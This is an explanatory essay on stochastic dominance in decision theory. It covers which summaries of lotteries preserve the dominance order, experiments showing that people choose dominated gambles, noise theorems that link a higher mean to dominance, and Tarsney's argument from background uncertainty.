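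The test works only for rules that depend only on the distribution. For example, under the rule "what the ticket pays if the coin lands heads", raising a ticket's payouts never lowers its number. But the number is 1 for a ticket that pays \$1 only on heads and 0 for a ticket that pays \$2 only on tails, although the second ticket dominates the first.

Laeven, Rosazza Gianin and Zullino (2023), in *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures*, call a rule *law-invariant* if it depends only on the distribution. They note that every order-preserving rule is both law-invariant and monotone state by state, but that law-invariance alone does not make a rule order-preserving. The chance of getting 2 or less, for instance, is law-invariant but falls as outcomes improve.

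Building the copies also requires enough states. Suppose there are only two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the rule is "the payout in the less likely state". Raising payouts never lowers the rule's value, and that value depends only on the distribution, because the probabilities show which payout belongs to which state. But the rule gives 0 to a lottery that pays 1 in the likelier state and nothing otherwise, and 1 to the lottery with those payouts swapped, so it ranks the worse lottery higher. It still passes the test because no rearrangement of these two states puts the lotteries in order. Laeven and colleagues assume a set of states with no indivisible lumps of probability, which makes it possible to define a uniform random number and use it to build the copies.

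### What a higher number implies

If an order-preserving summary is higher for X than for Y, then Y does not dominate X, because if it did, Y's number would be at least as high as X's. Someone who always picks the option with the highest number can therefore pick a strictly dominated option only if it ties with an option that dominates it. Such ties cannot happen if the summary is strictly order-preserving.

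One order-preserving summary can be higher for X than for Y without X dominating Y. Lottery B pays 1 or 3 with equal chance, and lottery D pays 2 for sure. The chance of getting more than 2 is 1/2 for B and 0 for D, but neither lottery dominates the other. X dominates Y exactly when every order-preserving summary is at least as high for X as for Y, because the chance of exceeding any given threshold is one of these summaries.

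A single number ranks or ties every pair, including the pairs that dominance leaves unranked, so choosing by one requires judgements beyond dominance. For example, a strictly order-preserving summary ranks sure payments by size, so those above some cut-off rank above B and those below it rank below B. Dominance requires only that the cut-off lie between 1 and 3. Under expected utility, it is about 1.87 if utility is the square root of the payout and about 2.24 if utility is the square. These cut-offs reflect different attitudes to risk, both compatible with dominance. Order preservation is therefore a reason to reject some summaries, but it can't show that the cut-off is in the right place for those that remain.

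### The case against choosing a dominated option

Russell derives the rule against choosing dominated options from two simpler principles. The first is that two options with the same probability distribution over outcomes are equally good. The second is that one option is better than another if it is certain to turn out at least as well and has some chance of turning out better.

Suppose X strictly dominates Y. Then there are copies X′ and Y′ such that X′ pays at least as much as Y′ in every state and more in some, so X′ is better than Y′. Each copy has the same distribution as its original, so X is exactly as good as X′ and Y is exactly as good as Y′. If "better than" is transitive, X is better than Y.

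Nothing in this argument says how to trade a good chance of a little against a small chance of a lot. Russell's defence of the state-by-state principle is that we evaluate an option by weighing the ways it might turn out. If each of those ways is at least as good under X′ as under Y′, then every point in favour of Y′ is at least as strong a point in favour of X′, however we do the weighing. This is why theorists who reject expected utility usually keep dominance. (Tarsney argues that dominance can also settle many choices that seem to turn on attitudes to risk, once we allow for uncertainty about everything else in the world.)

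### Regret and other concerns about particular states

Most critics reject the principle that only probabilities matter. One reason is regret. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give an example that they adapted from an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1992):

| | State 1 (18%) | State 2 (20%) | State 3 (42%) | State 4 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
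| Lottery K | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery L | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lotteries K and L both pay €30 with probability 20%. K pays €9 with probability 42% and L pays €9 with probability 38%, so K strictly dominates L. But someone who chooses K has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that L would have paid €30. Someone who chooses L can miss out on at most €21, by getting €9 when K would have paid €30. In the original experiment, which used a third of these amounts in pounds, 42% of the 90 participants chose the dominated lottery.

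L has lower expected regret than K only if regret grows more than proportionally with the amount missed. If regret is proportional to the amount missed, its expected value is 7.62 for K and 7.98 for L, so K is better by this measure too. If regret grows with the square of the amount missed, its expected value is about 195 for K and 122 for L, so L is better.

People who choose L for this reason should switch to K if we rearrange L's payouts so that it pays €30 in state 2, €9 in most of state 3 and nothing otherwise. L then never pays more than K and sometimes pays less. So they prefer the original L to K and K to the rearranged L, although both versions of L have the same distribution. Supporters of regret theory accept this. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that it is rational to want to avoid regret, and on that view the arrangement of the payouts matters.

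Defenders of dominance can reply that the euro amounts don't fully describe the outcomes. Russell counts everything that matters to how good an outcome is as part of that outcome. If regret matters, "nothing, having missed €30" is a worse outcome than "nothing, having missed €9", and K need not dominate L once the outcomes include the regret. This reply saves the principle, but it makes how good an option is depend on what else was available, so no summary of the money alone can be a complete guide for someone who feels regret.

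Money can also be worth more in some states than in others, as with insurance. Suppose someone has 10 and will lose it if it rains, which has probability 1/2. A policy pays 10 if it rains. A ticket pays 11 if a fair coin, tossed independently, lands heads. The ticket's payout dominates the policy's, yet a cautious person will take the policy. This doesn't violate dominance, because they care about their final position. They end up with 10 for sure if they take the policy, and with 0, 10, 11 or 21, each with probability 1/4, if they take the ticket. Neither of these final positions dominates the other. We therefore have to check, before applying dominance, that the number covers everything at stake and not only the option's payout.

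### Gaps in the ranking, and infinite values

Another objection arises when some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other. In Francis and Gustafsson's lawyer-or-poet case, one option dominates the other, yet however the coin lands, the chooser does not prefer the dominant option's outcome to the other's. Russell lists Schoenfield (2014) and Bales and colleagues (2014) as critics who deny that only probabilities matter in cases like this. Defenders answer that nothing of value depends on which side of the coin goes with which career.

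This objection cannot arise when outcomes are numbers and larger is always better. If X's outcome is never better than Y's, then Y's is at least as good in every state, so X cannot strictly dominate Y. The objection is still a reason against forcing careers, or health and income, onto a single scale to apply a summary.

Russell also lists critics who reject the principle when values are infinite, including Seidenfeld and colleagues (2009). An example with unbounded payouts illustrates the problem. Let Z pay 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so its mean is infinite. Given a separate fair coin toss, let X₁ pay 2Z on heads and 2 on tails, and let X₂ pay 2 on heads and 2Z on tails. Both have the same distribution as Z, but their average is always Z + 1, which is better than Z in every state. So if options with the same distribution are equally good, X₁ and X₂ are each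 exactly as good as Z, yet their average is better than Z.

One response is to give up the idea that only probabilities matter, and another is to give up the idea that the average of two equally good options is no better than either. The second idea is hard to deny for someone who values money by its mean, but much less compelling in general. The problem doesn't arise when the mean is finite, so the example gives no reason to accept a dominated option in ordinary choices.

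### Weighting each probability separately

A rule for ranking lotteries can violate dominance without anyone intending it to. The best-known example is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose. They had found that people seem to give small probabilities too much weight, so they replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Leaving some details aside, a lottery that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing has the value

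w(p)u(x) + w(q)u(y),

where u is a utility function with u(0) = 0.

For example, suppose u(x) = x and w(p) = √p. A lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing has the value 0.707 × 100 = 70.7. If half of that chance of winning 100 is replaced by a chance of winning 99, the new lottery pays 100 with probability 0.25 and 99 with probability 0.25. It is strictly dominated by the first lottery, but its value is higher, at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 99 = 99.5. The value rises because two separate chances of 0.25 have a combined weight of 1, compared with 0.707 for a single chance of 0.5.

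If each probability is weighted separately, every w except w(p) = p violates dominance somewhere. Suppose u is continuous and increasing. One lottery gives a chance p + q of x, and a second gives a chance p of x and a chance q of slightly less than x. The second must not have the higher value, so as the difference shrinks to zero, we get w(p) + w(q) ≤ w(p + q). If the second lottery instead gives a chance q of slightly more than x, the same reasoning gives w(p) + w(q) ≥ w(p + q). So w must be additive, and the only increasing additive function with w(1) = 1 is w(p) = p, which gives expected utility.

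Kahneman and Tversky knew of the problem and assumed that people edit their options before evaluating them. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, recount that one editing rule was to combine equal outcomes. That rule doesn't apply to 100 and 99, which are not equal. Another rule was to discard any visibly dominated option, but this leads to cycles. In the example, a sure 80 has the value 80, so people would choose the split lottery (99.5) over the sure 80, the sure 80 over the unsplit lottery (70.7), and the unsplit lottery over the split one, which it visibly dominates.

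### Weighting tail probabilities instead

The economist John Quiggin found a better solution in 1982, which was to apply the weighting function to tail probabilities. Suppose a lottery's possible payouts, from lowest to highest, are x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Its *rank-dependent utility* is

u(x₀) + Σ W(P(X ≥ xₖ)) × (u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)),

with the sum running from k = 1 to n. W is an increasing function with W(0) = 0 and W(1) = 1. The lottery is sure to provide at least the utility of the lowest payout. Each further step up in utility then counts in proportion to the weighted chance of getting at least that far.

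This rule is order-preserving. We can calculate the values of two lotteries using a single list of all their payouts, which leaves both values unchanged. If X dominates Y, then for every payout on the list, X is at least as likely as Y to pay at least that much. W is increasing and no step in utility is negative, so every term in the sum, and therefore the sum itself, is at least as large for X as for Y.

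With W(p) = √p and u(x) = x, the lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.5 still has a value of 70.7. In the split version, the chance of getting at least 99 is 0.5 and the chance of getting 100 is 0.25. Its value is 0.707 × 99 + 0.5 × 1 = 70.5, so the dominated lottery now ranks lower.

Birnbaum and Navarrete write the same rule as a sum over outcomes, from best to worst. Each outcome's utility is multiplied by the weight W(Pᵢ) − W(Pᵢ₋₁), where Pᵢ is the chance of doing at least that well and Pᵢ₋₁ is the chance of doing better. Splitting an outcome has no effect because the weights of its parts add up to the weight of the whole. For example, if the best outcome has probability p + q and we split it into parts with probabilities p and q, their weights are W(p) and W(p + q) − W(p), which add up to W(p + q).

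The rule still allows people to give extra weight to unlikely extremes, as prospect theory was meant to describe. Tversky and Kahneman adopted it in 1992 in *cumulative prospect theory*. Mao and Wang (2022), in *Fractional Stochastic Dominance in Rank-dependent Utility and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, write both theories with an increasing function h that transforms the distribution function. This is equivalent to transforming the tail probability with W, where h(p) = 1 − W(1 − p). Cumulative prospect theory differs in using separate functions for losses and gains. Increasing h and u are enough to respect first-order dominance, but rank-dependent utility respects second-order dominance only if both are also concave.

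### Birnbaum and Navarrete's experiment

Cumulative prospect theory implies that people never prefer a dominated gamble, apart from random errors. In 1997 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum published a recipe for gambles that should make most people do exactly that. It starts with a gamble that pays \$12 with probability 0.10 and \$96 with probability 0.90:

- To make a better gamble, split the \$12 in two and raise one part to \$14.
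- To make a worse gamble, split the \$96 in two and lower one part to \$90.

The better gamble dominates the original, which dominates the worse one. But the better gamble has two bad outcomes and one good one, while the worse gamble has two good outcomes and one bad one. Birnbaum's models take a weighted average in which each listed outcome has its own weight, so splitting a good outcome makes a gamble more attractive and splitting a bad one makes it less attractive. With parameters from an earlier study, one of these models gives a value of \$63.23 for the worse gamble and \$56.99 for the better one.

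Birnbaum and Navarrete tested the prediction on 100 undergraduates, who worked through a booklet of 134 choices between gambles. Four of the choices followed the recipe:

| Dominating gamble | Dominated gamble | Chose the dominated gamble |
|---|---|---|
| \$12 (5%), \$14 (5%), \$96 (90%) | \$12 (10%), \$90 (5%), \$96 (85%) | 73% |
| \$3 (6%), \$5 (6%), \$97 (88%) | \$3 (12%), \$92 (4%), \$97 (84%) | 61% |
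| \$6 (2%), \$8 (3%), \$99 (95%) | \$6 (5%), \$91 (3%), \$99 (92%) | 73% |
| \$4 (1%), \$7 (1%), \$95 (98%) | \$4 (2%), \$89 (2%), \$95 (96%) | 73% |

Across the four choices, the violation rate was 70%. Forty-one students chose the dominated gamble all four times, and only nine never chose it. Random answers would give a rate of 50%, so carelessness cannot explain the result. The booklet also included 12 checks in which dominance was obvious, such as a pair of gambles identical except that one had a higher prize. The violation rate on these checks was 4%.

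The experimenters had excluded four people who failed more than two of these checks, and a reviewer wondered whether this had biased the result. According to a supplement, *Additional details for Birnbaum and Navarrete Paper*, they then gave 38 more students a shorter booklet without any checks and excluded nobody. The rate in this group was 67%.

The violations would have cost the students little, because the dominating gambles are worth only 15 to 40 cents more on average. But the students did not treat the choice as a near tie. When they stated how much they would pay to have their preferred gamble instead of the other, they offered on average about \$8 more for the dominated gamble.

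Anyone who violates dominance in this recipe must break at least one of three rules: that preferences are transitive, that raising a prize improves a gamble, and that splitting an outcome into equal parts makes no difference. People rarely fail the obvious checks, which suggests that the third rule is the one they break.

### Does the display matter?

If splitting causes the violations, more splitting should remove them. The first pair of gambles in the table can be rewritten with four matching lines each:

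| Probability | Dominating gamble | Dominated gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | \$96 | \$96 |
| 5% | \$96 | \$90 |
| 5% | \$14 | \$12 |
| 5% | \$12 | \$12 |

The gambles are the same as before, but now the first is visibly at least as good on every line. Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles*, compared the two forms in four studies with 3,440 participants, a few of whom played one of their chosen gambles for real money. On average, participants violated dominance in 64% of choices in the original form and 12% in the matching form.

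Other changes to the display made much less difference. Birnbaum tried text, pie charts, numbers of tickets and lists of equally likely prizes, and most people still chose the dominated gamble. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested in 1986 that violations come from labels that make different events look the same, such as marbles of the same colour in two urns with different contents, but their experiment changed both the labels and the splitting. When Birnbaum varied the two separately, the violation rate in the unsplit form was 75% with matching colours and 74% with different ones.

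One display stated the chance of winning *at least* each prize. Dominance is defined by comparing these probabilities, so participants could have identified the better gamble directly from the display. In the two test choices, 80% and 86% of them chose the dominated gamble, compared with 59% and 65% of a control group who saw ordinary probabilities. People evidently do not check for dominance by comparing tail probabilities, even when shown them.

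Teaching people to split the gambles themselves helps only a little. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, had participants switch back and forth at least six times between the original and matching forms of a choice. Before this training, 68% chose the dominated gamble in the original form, compared with 18% of a separate group who saw the matching form. In a second experiment, training reduced the rate from 70% to 59%, while the rate stayed at about 66% in a control group that waited instead.

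### Are the violations mistakes?

People who chose the dominated gamble seem to have misread the gambles, and their choices give no reason to think that they reject dominance as a principle. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also asked some participants which gamble was more likely to give a better outcome. Nearly everyone named the gamble they had chosen, including those who had chosen the dominated one. Those who named the dominated gamble were wrong, because if we draw from the two gambles independently, the dominating one pays more 14% of the time, the dominated one pays more 9% of the time, and otherwise they tie. In another group, whose members could say they were indifferent, only 17 out of 401 did so before training.

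Choices driven by regret may be different. Herweg and colleagues showed participants four principles of choice, including first-order dominance, and asked whether they would let each one choose for them. Participants then chose between lotteries like K and L, and could later revise both their choices and their view of the principles. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the principle, and as intentional if the person kept their choice and did not endorse the principle.

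Almost 70% of the classifiable violations were intentional. Significantly more people violated each of the other three principles intentionally than by mistake, but this was not true of first-order dominance. An earlier experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for all the principles. According to a previous version of the paper by Herweg and colleagues (2024), participants who found that their choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed were almost three times as likely to change the choices as to give up the principle. Herweg and colleagues suspect that the design favored the principles, partly because it presented them alongside implausible alternatives.

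People sometimes choose dominated options, and theories that assume dominance miss these choices. Economists have mostly responded to failures of expected utility by relaxing its independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions should not change which is preferred. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility together, person by person, and found that most participants' departures from independence were small relative to their departures from consistent ordering, from dominance or from both. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance as salience effects* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster) explains the effects of splitting with a version of salience theory, in which people give more weight to outcomes that stand out.

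## Does the mean preserve the order?

The mean is order-preserving, and strictly so among lotteries with finite means. This follows from the increasing-functions condition, since the mean is the case g(x) = x. A second proof, which treats the mean as an area under the tail probabilities, also shows how one lottery can have a higher mean than another without dominating it.

### The mean as an area

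Take a lottery X that never pays less than 0. A payout of x exceeds every threshold from 0 up to x, and those thresholds cover a total length of x. If we average over the payouts, each threshold counts in proportion to the probability that X exceeds it:

E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X > t) dt.

Lottery B, which pays 1 or 3 with equal chance, has tail probability 1 from 0 to 1 and ½ from 1 to 3. Its mean is the area under the tail probability, 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. The same calculation gives 1 for A (a sure 1) and 3 for C (a sure 3), so the means rise in the order of dominance. A dominant lottery never has a lower mean, because its tail probability is at least as high at every threshold and so has at least as much area under it.

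If a lottery can also pay negative amounts, we apply the formula to gains and losses separately:

E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X > t) dt − ∫₋∞^0 P(X ≤ t) dt.

If X dominates Y, the first integral is at least as large for X as for Y and the second is no larger, so E[X] ≥ E[Y]. When both means are finite, subtracting one formula from the other gives the earlier formula for a difference in expected utility, with u(x) = x:

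E[X] − E[Y] = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) dt,

with the integral running over the whole number line. The difference in means is thus the area between the two distribution functions.

Suppose X dominates Y and their means are finite and equal. The gap F_Y − F_X is never negative, and its total area is zero. If the gap were positive at some t, it would stay above half its value at t for a short distance to the right, because distribution functions are continuous from the right. The total area would then be positive, a contradiction. So the gap is zero everywhere, and X and Y have the same distribution.

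Strict dominance therefore means a strictly higher mean, as long as the means are finite. So if two lotteries have the same finite mean but different distributions, neither dominates the other.

### A higher mean does not imply dominance

B has a higher mean than a sure payment of 1.5 but does not dominate it. From 1 to 1.5, the sure payment's tail probability is higher by 1/2, an area of 0.25 in its favour. From 1.5 to 3, B's tail probability is higher by 1/2, an area of 0.75 in B's favour. The net area, 0.5, is the difference in means. In the mean, the second area offsets the first, but dominance requires B's tail probability to be at least as high as the sure payment's at every value.

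Choosing by the mean therefore needs a justification beyond dominance, and Tarsney finds the two usual ones inadequate. The first, that someone who faces a long series of independent gambles will almost certainly do best by picking the highest mean each time, relies on an infinitely long series, which nobody faces. The second derives expected utility from axioms about consistent preference, but the axioms don't specify the utility function, so they don't require anyone to maximise expected money or expected lives saved. Someone who always wants to save more lives can satisfy all the axioms and still prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

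### Noise that turns a higher mean into dominance

A third justification starts from dominance itself. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) proved that if two lotteries X and Y have finite means and E[X] > E[Y], then there is some random noise Z, independent of X and Y, such that X + Z strictly dominates Y + Z. The theorem assumes nothing else about X and Y. If all their moments are finite (the means of |X|, |X|², |X|³ and so on, and likewise for Y), we can choose a Z whose moments are all finite too. Adding more independent noise never undoes the dominance.

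If Z has density f, the gap between the new distribution functions is

F_{Y+Z}(s) − F_{X+Z}(s) = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) f(s − t) dt.

Adding noise spreads out the original gap without changing its total area, because f integrates to 1. The converse of the theorem therefore also holds. If X's mean is no higher than Y's, the area is zero or negative, so no noise can make the gap positive at some points without making it negative at others.

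The formula also suggests why the theorem should be true. At each s, the new gap is a weighted sum of the old one, with weights f(s − t). If f were flat, all the weights would be equal, and the sum would be positive because the total area is positive. No density is flat everywhere, but a very wide one is nearly flat around its centre, so the difficulty is in the tails.

Suppose we add normal noise with a standard deviation of 100 to both a sure payment of 2.1 and B, whose mean is 2. The sure payment then has the higher tail probability at thresholds up to about 2,000, or 20 standard deviations, and B has the higher one beyond that. The normal density falls proportionally faster the further out we go, so B's chance of starting from 3 eventually outweighs its lower mean. Wider normal noise moves the point where the order reverses further out but never removes it.

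Double-exponential (Laplace) noise does better. Its density falls exponentially on either side of the centre. If it falls by a factor of e every 5 units, the chance that x + Z exceeds a threshold above all the payouts is proportional to e^(x/5). For the sure payment this factor is e^0.42 = 1.5220, and for B it is the average of e^0.2 and e^0.6, which is 1.5218. The sure payment is therefore very slightly ahead, by the same proportion at every such threshold. It stays ahead more easily at lower thresholds, so the sure payment plus noise dominates. If the density falls by a factor of e every 4 units, dominance fails.

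Pomatto and colleagues show that thick tails are necessary whenever X has the higher mean but Y has the higher top payout. The function exp(kx) is increasing for any positive k, so if X + Z dominates Y + Z and the expectations are finite,

E[exp(kX)] × E[exp(kZ)] ≥ E[exp(kY)] × E[exp(kZ)].

But E[exp(kY)] is larger than E[exp(kX)] when k is large, because Y's top payout then outweighs everything else. So E[exp(kZ)] must be infinite for some k. This rules out normal noise and any noise with a maximum and a minimum.

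To cover every pair of lotteries, they start with a wide normal variable W and add a random number N of further terms:

Z = W + U₁ + … + U_N,

where N equals n with probability (1 − ε)εⁿ. With only W, there may be thresholds where the gap still has the wrong sign, but only slightly. The distribution of the U's puts extra probability where it will outweigh these errors. Adding one such term creates smaller errors of its own, which the chance of a second term outweighs, and so on. A wider W allows a smaller ε, so Z can be almost indistinguishable from normal noise.

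For a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning \$12 or losing \$10, this construction gives noise with a standard deviation of \$3,525. About 99% of the time, the noise is just its normal part. Pomatto and colleagues consider such noise plausible compared with the risk of losing a job or of a change in house prices. A variant with a standard deviation of at most \$3,000 works for every pair of lotteries that pay between −\$10 and \$10 and whose means differ by at least \$1.

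For a finite list of lotteries with different means and finite moments, a single noise variable Z is enough to rank the whole list by the mean. Anyone who faces that noise and respects dominance must then choose from the list as if they were risk-neutral. This includes people with rank-dependent utility, who may be very cautious without the noise.

### Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty

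Tarsney independently discovered the same effect and built a theory of choice on it. A person's final outcome is often the sum of what their chosen option yields and a background amount that their choice does not affect. For instance, someone choosing a pension fund cares about their total wealth at retirement, which includes all their other assets.

Suppose an option saves two lives or loses one, with equal chance, and the alternative is to do nothing. For any level x, the gamble lifts the total to x or above if it succeeds and the background was less than 2 short of x, and drops the total below x if it fails and the background was at x or less than 1 above it. So the gamble dominates doing nothing if, for every x, the background is more likely to be in the 2 units below x than in the 1 unit from x upwards. This holds if the background density never changes by more than a factor of 2 within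 3 units.

Tarsney's general condition compares two areas, one where the first option's tail probability is higher and one where it is lower. The first option dominates if the ratio of these areas exceeds the largest factor by which the background density can change over the range from the worst payout to the best. For the \$12 and \$10 gamble, the areas are 6 and 5, so the ratio is 1.2, and the range is \$22. Double-exponential noise that falls by a factor of e every \$121 changes by a factor of at most 1.199 over that range, so the condition holds. The standard deviation of this noise is about \$171, roughly a twentieth of the standard deviation in Pomatto and colleagues' construction.

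A second theorem shows that an option with a higher mean may not dominate when that mean depends on a tiny chance of a huge gain. Tarsney illustrates this with a background value that follows a double-exponential distribution and has a 95% chance of falling within 500 lives of the centre. Each gamble in the table loses one life with probability 1/2, saves some lives with probability p and otherwise does nothing.

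| Lives saved if it succeeds | Higher mean than doing nothing if p exceeds | Dominates doing nothing if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

The two conditions are almost the same for the modest gamble, but for the long shot, dominance requires a probability of success about twelve times as high as the other condition does.

Suppose the choice is between saving one life for sure and a small chance of saving an astronomical number. The gamble cannot dominate if its chance of success is much below one divided by the interquartile range of the background distribution. If that range is a billion lives, the cut-off is around one in a billion, and it is almost the same whether the gamble could save 10⁵² lives or infinitely many. By contrast, maximising the expected number of lives saved requires taking even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² lives.

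Tarsney therefore proposes that choosing an option is rational exactly when no other option strictly dominates it. In ordinary choices, this rule nearly reproduces the ranking by means, and it lets people decline extreme long shots.

The proposal needs a wide background with thick tails. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total amount of value in the world should have one, since they don't know how many beings the universe contains or how well those beings' lives go. With thinner tails, they would have to become ever more confident, as the numbers grow, that the total falls in one narrow range rather than the next, without evidence to distinguish the two. And if they give any credence to a thick-tailed distribution, their overall distribution has thick tails too, because the thickest tail outweighs the others far enough out.

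### Objections to Tarsney's argument

Tarsney uses the case of Methuselah to explain why uncertainty about distant galaxies could affect whether to take a gamble here, which seems odd at first. Methuselah is the only being in the universe, and he can have 100 happy years for sure or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a very wide, thick-tailed distribution. The sure option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble now gives a better chance than the sure option of reaching 100, or any other total, so it is hard to see any remaining reason to choose the sure option.

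The reply works for people who care about the total. Someone who cares only about the difference they make has no reason to include the background, so the two options remain unranked for them.

A more serious problem is that the theorems require the background to be independent of what the option yields, but some uncertainties affect both. Someone who doubts that chickens are conscious is therefore unsure both how much suffering the world contains and how much good an animal charity does. They can apply the theorems separately to the case where chickens are conscious and the case where they are not, but the better option may differ between the two.

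Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to replace expected value with dominance altogether, and would use dominance as a backup where expected values fail. He and Tarsney differ most over long shots with finite means, where Tarsney permits either choice and Sempere would still choose by the mean. Tarsney also offers the weaker conclusion that people who accept the axioms of expected utility can keep them and add background uncertainty. Tarsney lists a later paper as forthcoming in *Noûs*, and its title, *Expected Value, to a Point*, suggests a more conciliatory position.

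Tarsney thinks the most likely objection is that dominance requires too much, since with wide enough background uncertainty it can require taking gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Tarsney would accept those gambles, because the case for dominance is stronger than anyone's intuitions about such small probabilities. That seems right if the background uncertainty is independent and additive, but those assumptions are much less certain than dominance.

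### When the mean is infinite or undefined

If we allow infinite values, the mean still preserves the order, but not strictly. For example, the *St Petersburg* lottery pays 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so its mean is infinite. Adding 1 to every payout gives a lottery that strictly dominates the original, but its mean is also infinite.

The mean also ranks the St Petersburg lottery above every sure payment. The lottery dominates a sure payment only if that payment is 2 or less, so choosing a sure 100 over the lottery is consistent with dominance. Adding background noise to both options can make the lottery dominate somewhat larger sure payments, but only up to a limit that depends on the noise.

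Some lotteries have no mean. In the *Pasadena* game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The payouts weighted by their probabilities are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. These terms sum to about 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can give any total, and nothing about the lottery favours one order. Both integrals in the two-sided formula for the mean are infinite. The *Altadena* game adds 1 to every Pasadena payout. Altadena therefore strictly dominates Pasadena, although neither game has a mean.

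If X dominates Y, the area between their distribution functions still has a definite value, though it may be infinite, because the gap F_Y − F_X is never negative. If the dominance is strict, the area is positive. For Altadena and Pasadena it is 1, because shifting any distribution up by 1 creates a gap of that area. But the area is defined for a pair of lotteries, so it is not a summary of a single lottery. It can also be undefined when neither lottery dominates, as with Pasadena and a sure payment of 0.

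Dominance can also compare different chances of an infinite payout. Suppose one option has a 1% chance of an infinite reward, a second has a 10% chance, and both otherwise pay 10. Both means are infinite, but the second option strictly dominates the first.

Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence supports a distribution of this kind for the value of the future, one that resembles the Pasadena game. Wilkinson extends expected value theory to handle such distributions. Methuselah's box raises the same problem because it draws from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so thick that it has no mean. Methuselah's total therefore has no mean under either option. The gamble still dominates, and the area between the two distribution functions is 50 years, which is the difference between the means of the two options without the box.

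### Summaries that add up over independent lotteries

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, asked which other order-preserving summaries are *additive*, meaning that the summary of X + Y is the summary of X plus the summary of Y whenever X and Y are independent. They also required the summary of a sure payment of c to be c. The median preserves the order but is not additive. Variance is additive, but a distribution that dominates another can have the smaller variance.

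One family of summaries passes both tests. For any number a other than 0, let

K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[exp(aX)].

It is additive because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. It preserves the order when a is positive because exp(ax) rises with x. When a is negative, exp(ax) falls as x rises, but dividing by a reverses the direction again.

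K_a(X) is the sure payment that someone with a particular exponential utility function finds as good as X. Negative values of a describe people who dislike risk, and positive values describe people who like it. For lottery B, K₋₁ is about 1.57 and K₁ is about 2.43. K_a approaches the mean as a approaches 0, the lowest possible payout as a goes to minus infinity, and the highest possible payout as a goes to plus infinity.

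Mu and colleagues proved that, on bounded lotteries, the additive order-preserving summaries are exactly the weighted averages of the K_a, which include the mean, the minimum and the maximum. So someone who is cautious about some risks and fond of others can still use an additive summary.

Additivity matters when several people make separate decisions for one organisation. Suppose one manager uses K₁ and chooses B over a sure 2.4. Another uses K₋₁ and chooses a sure 1.6 over an independent copy of B. Their total is 2.6 or 4.6 with equal chance. If each had made the opposite choice, the total would have been 3.4 or 5.4 with equal chance, which strictly dominates what they got. Mu and colleagues show that independent decisions are guaranteed to avoid this problem exactly when everyone uses the same additive order-preserving summary.

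The choice narrows when the summary must also give a finite number to lotteries with thick tails. Pomatto and colleagues had already shown that on the set of all lotteries with finite moments, only the mean is left. Their proof uses the noise theorem. Let S be an additive order-preserving summary with S(c) = c, and suppose E[X] > E[Y]. Choose Z so that X + Z dominates Y + Z. Then

S(X) + S(Z) = S(X + Z) ≥ S(Y + Z) = S(Y) + S(Z),

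so S(X) ≥ S(Y). Comparing X with sure payments just above and just below its mean then shows that S(X) must equal E[X].

This proof does not work for bounded lotteries because the noise it needs is usually unbounded. The other summaries in the family fail on the larger set because K_a is infinite for some thick-tailed lotteries when a is positive and minus infinity for others when a is negative.

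According to Mu and colleagues, Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2020) proved that the mean is again the only possibility on the set of all lotteries with a finite mean, and that no summary with these properties exists on the set of all lotteries. These results support the mean only for someone who accepts additivity, which is a strong requirement. If additivity must also hold for lotteries that depend on each other, the mean is the only summary that qualifies, even on bounded lotteries.

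## Does the median preserve the order?

The median preserves the order, but only weakly. A lottery never has a lower median than one it dominates, provided we pick the median by the same rule for both. But the two medians can be equal even when the dominance is strict. The same is true of every other quantile.

### Lotteries with more than one median

A median of X is a number m such that X has at least a 50% chance of being m or less and at least a 50% chance of being m or more. The lower median, q(1/2), is the smallest median. The upper median is the largest, and F(t) is greater than 1/2 for every t above it and at most 1/2 for every t below it. Every number between the two is also a median.

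Suppose X dominates Y, so that F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t. X's lower median is at least as high as Y's by the quantile condition at p = 1/2. F_Y(t) is above 1/2 wherever F_X(t) is, so F_Y rises above 1/2 at the same point as F_X or at a lower one. X's upper median is therefore also at least as high as Y's. The midpoint of the lower and upper medians preserves the order because both of them do.

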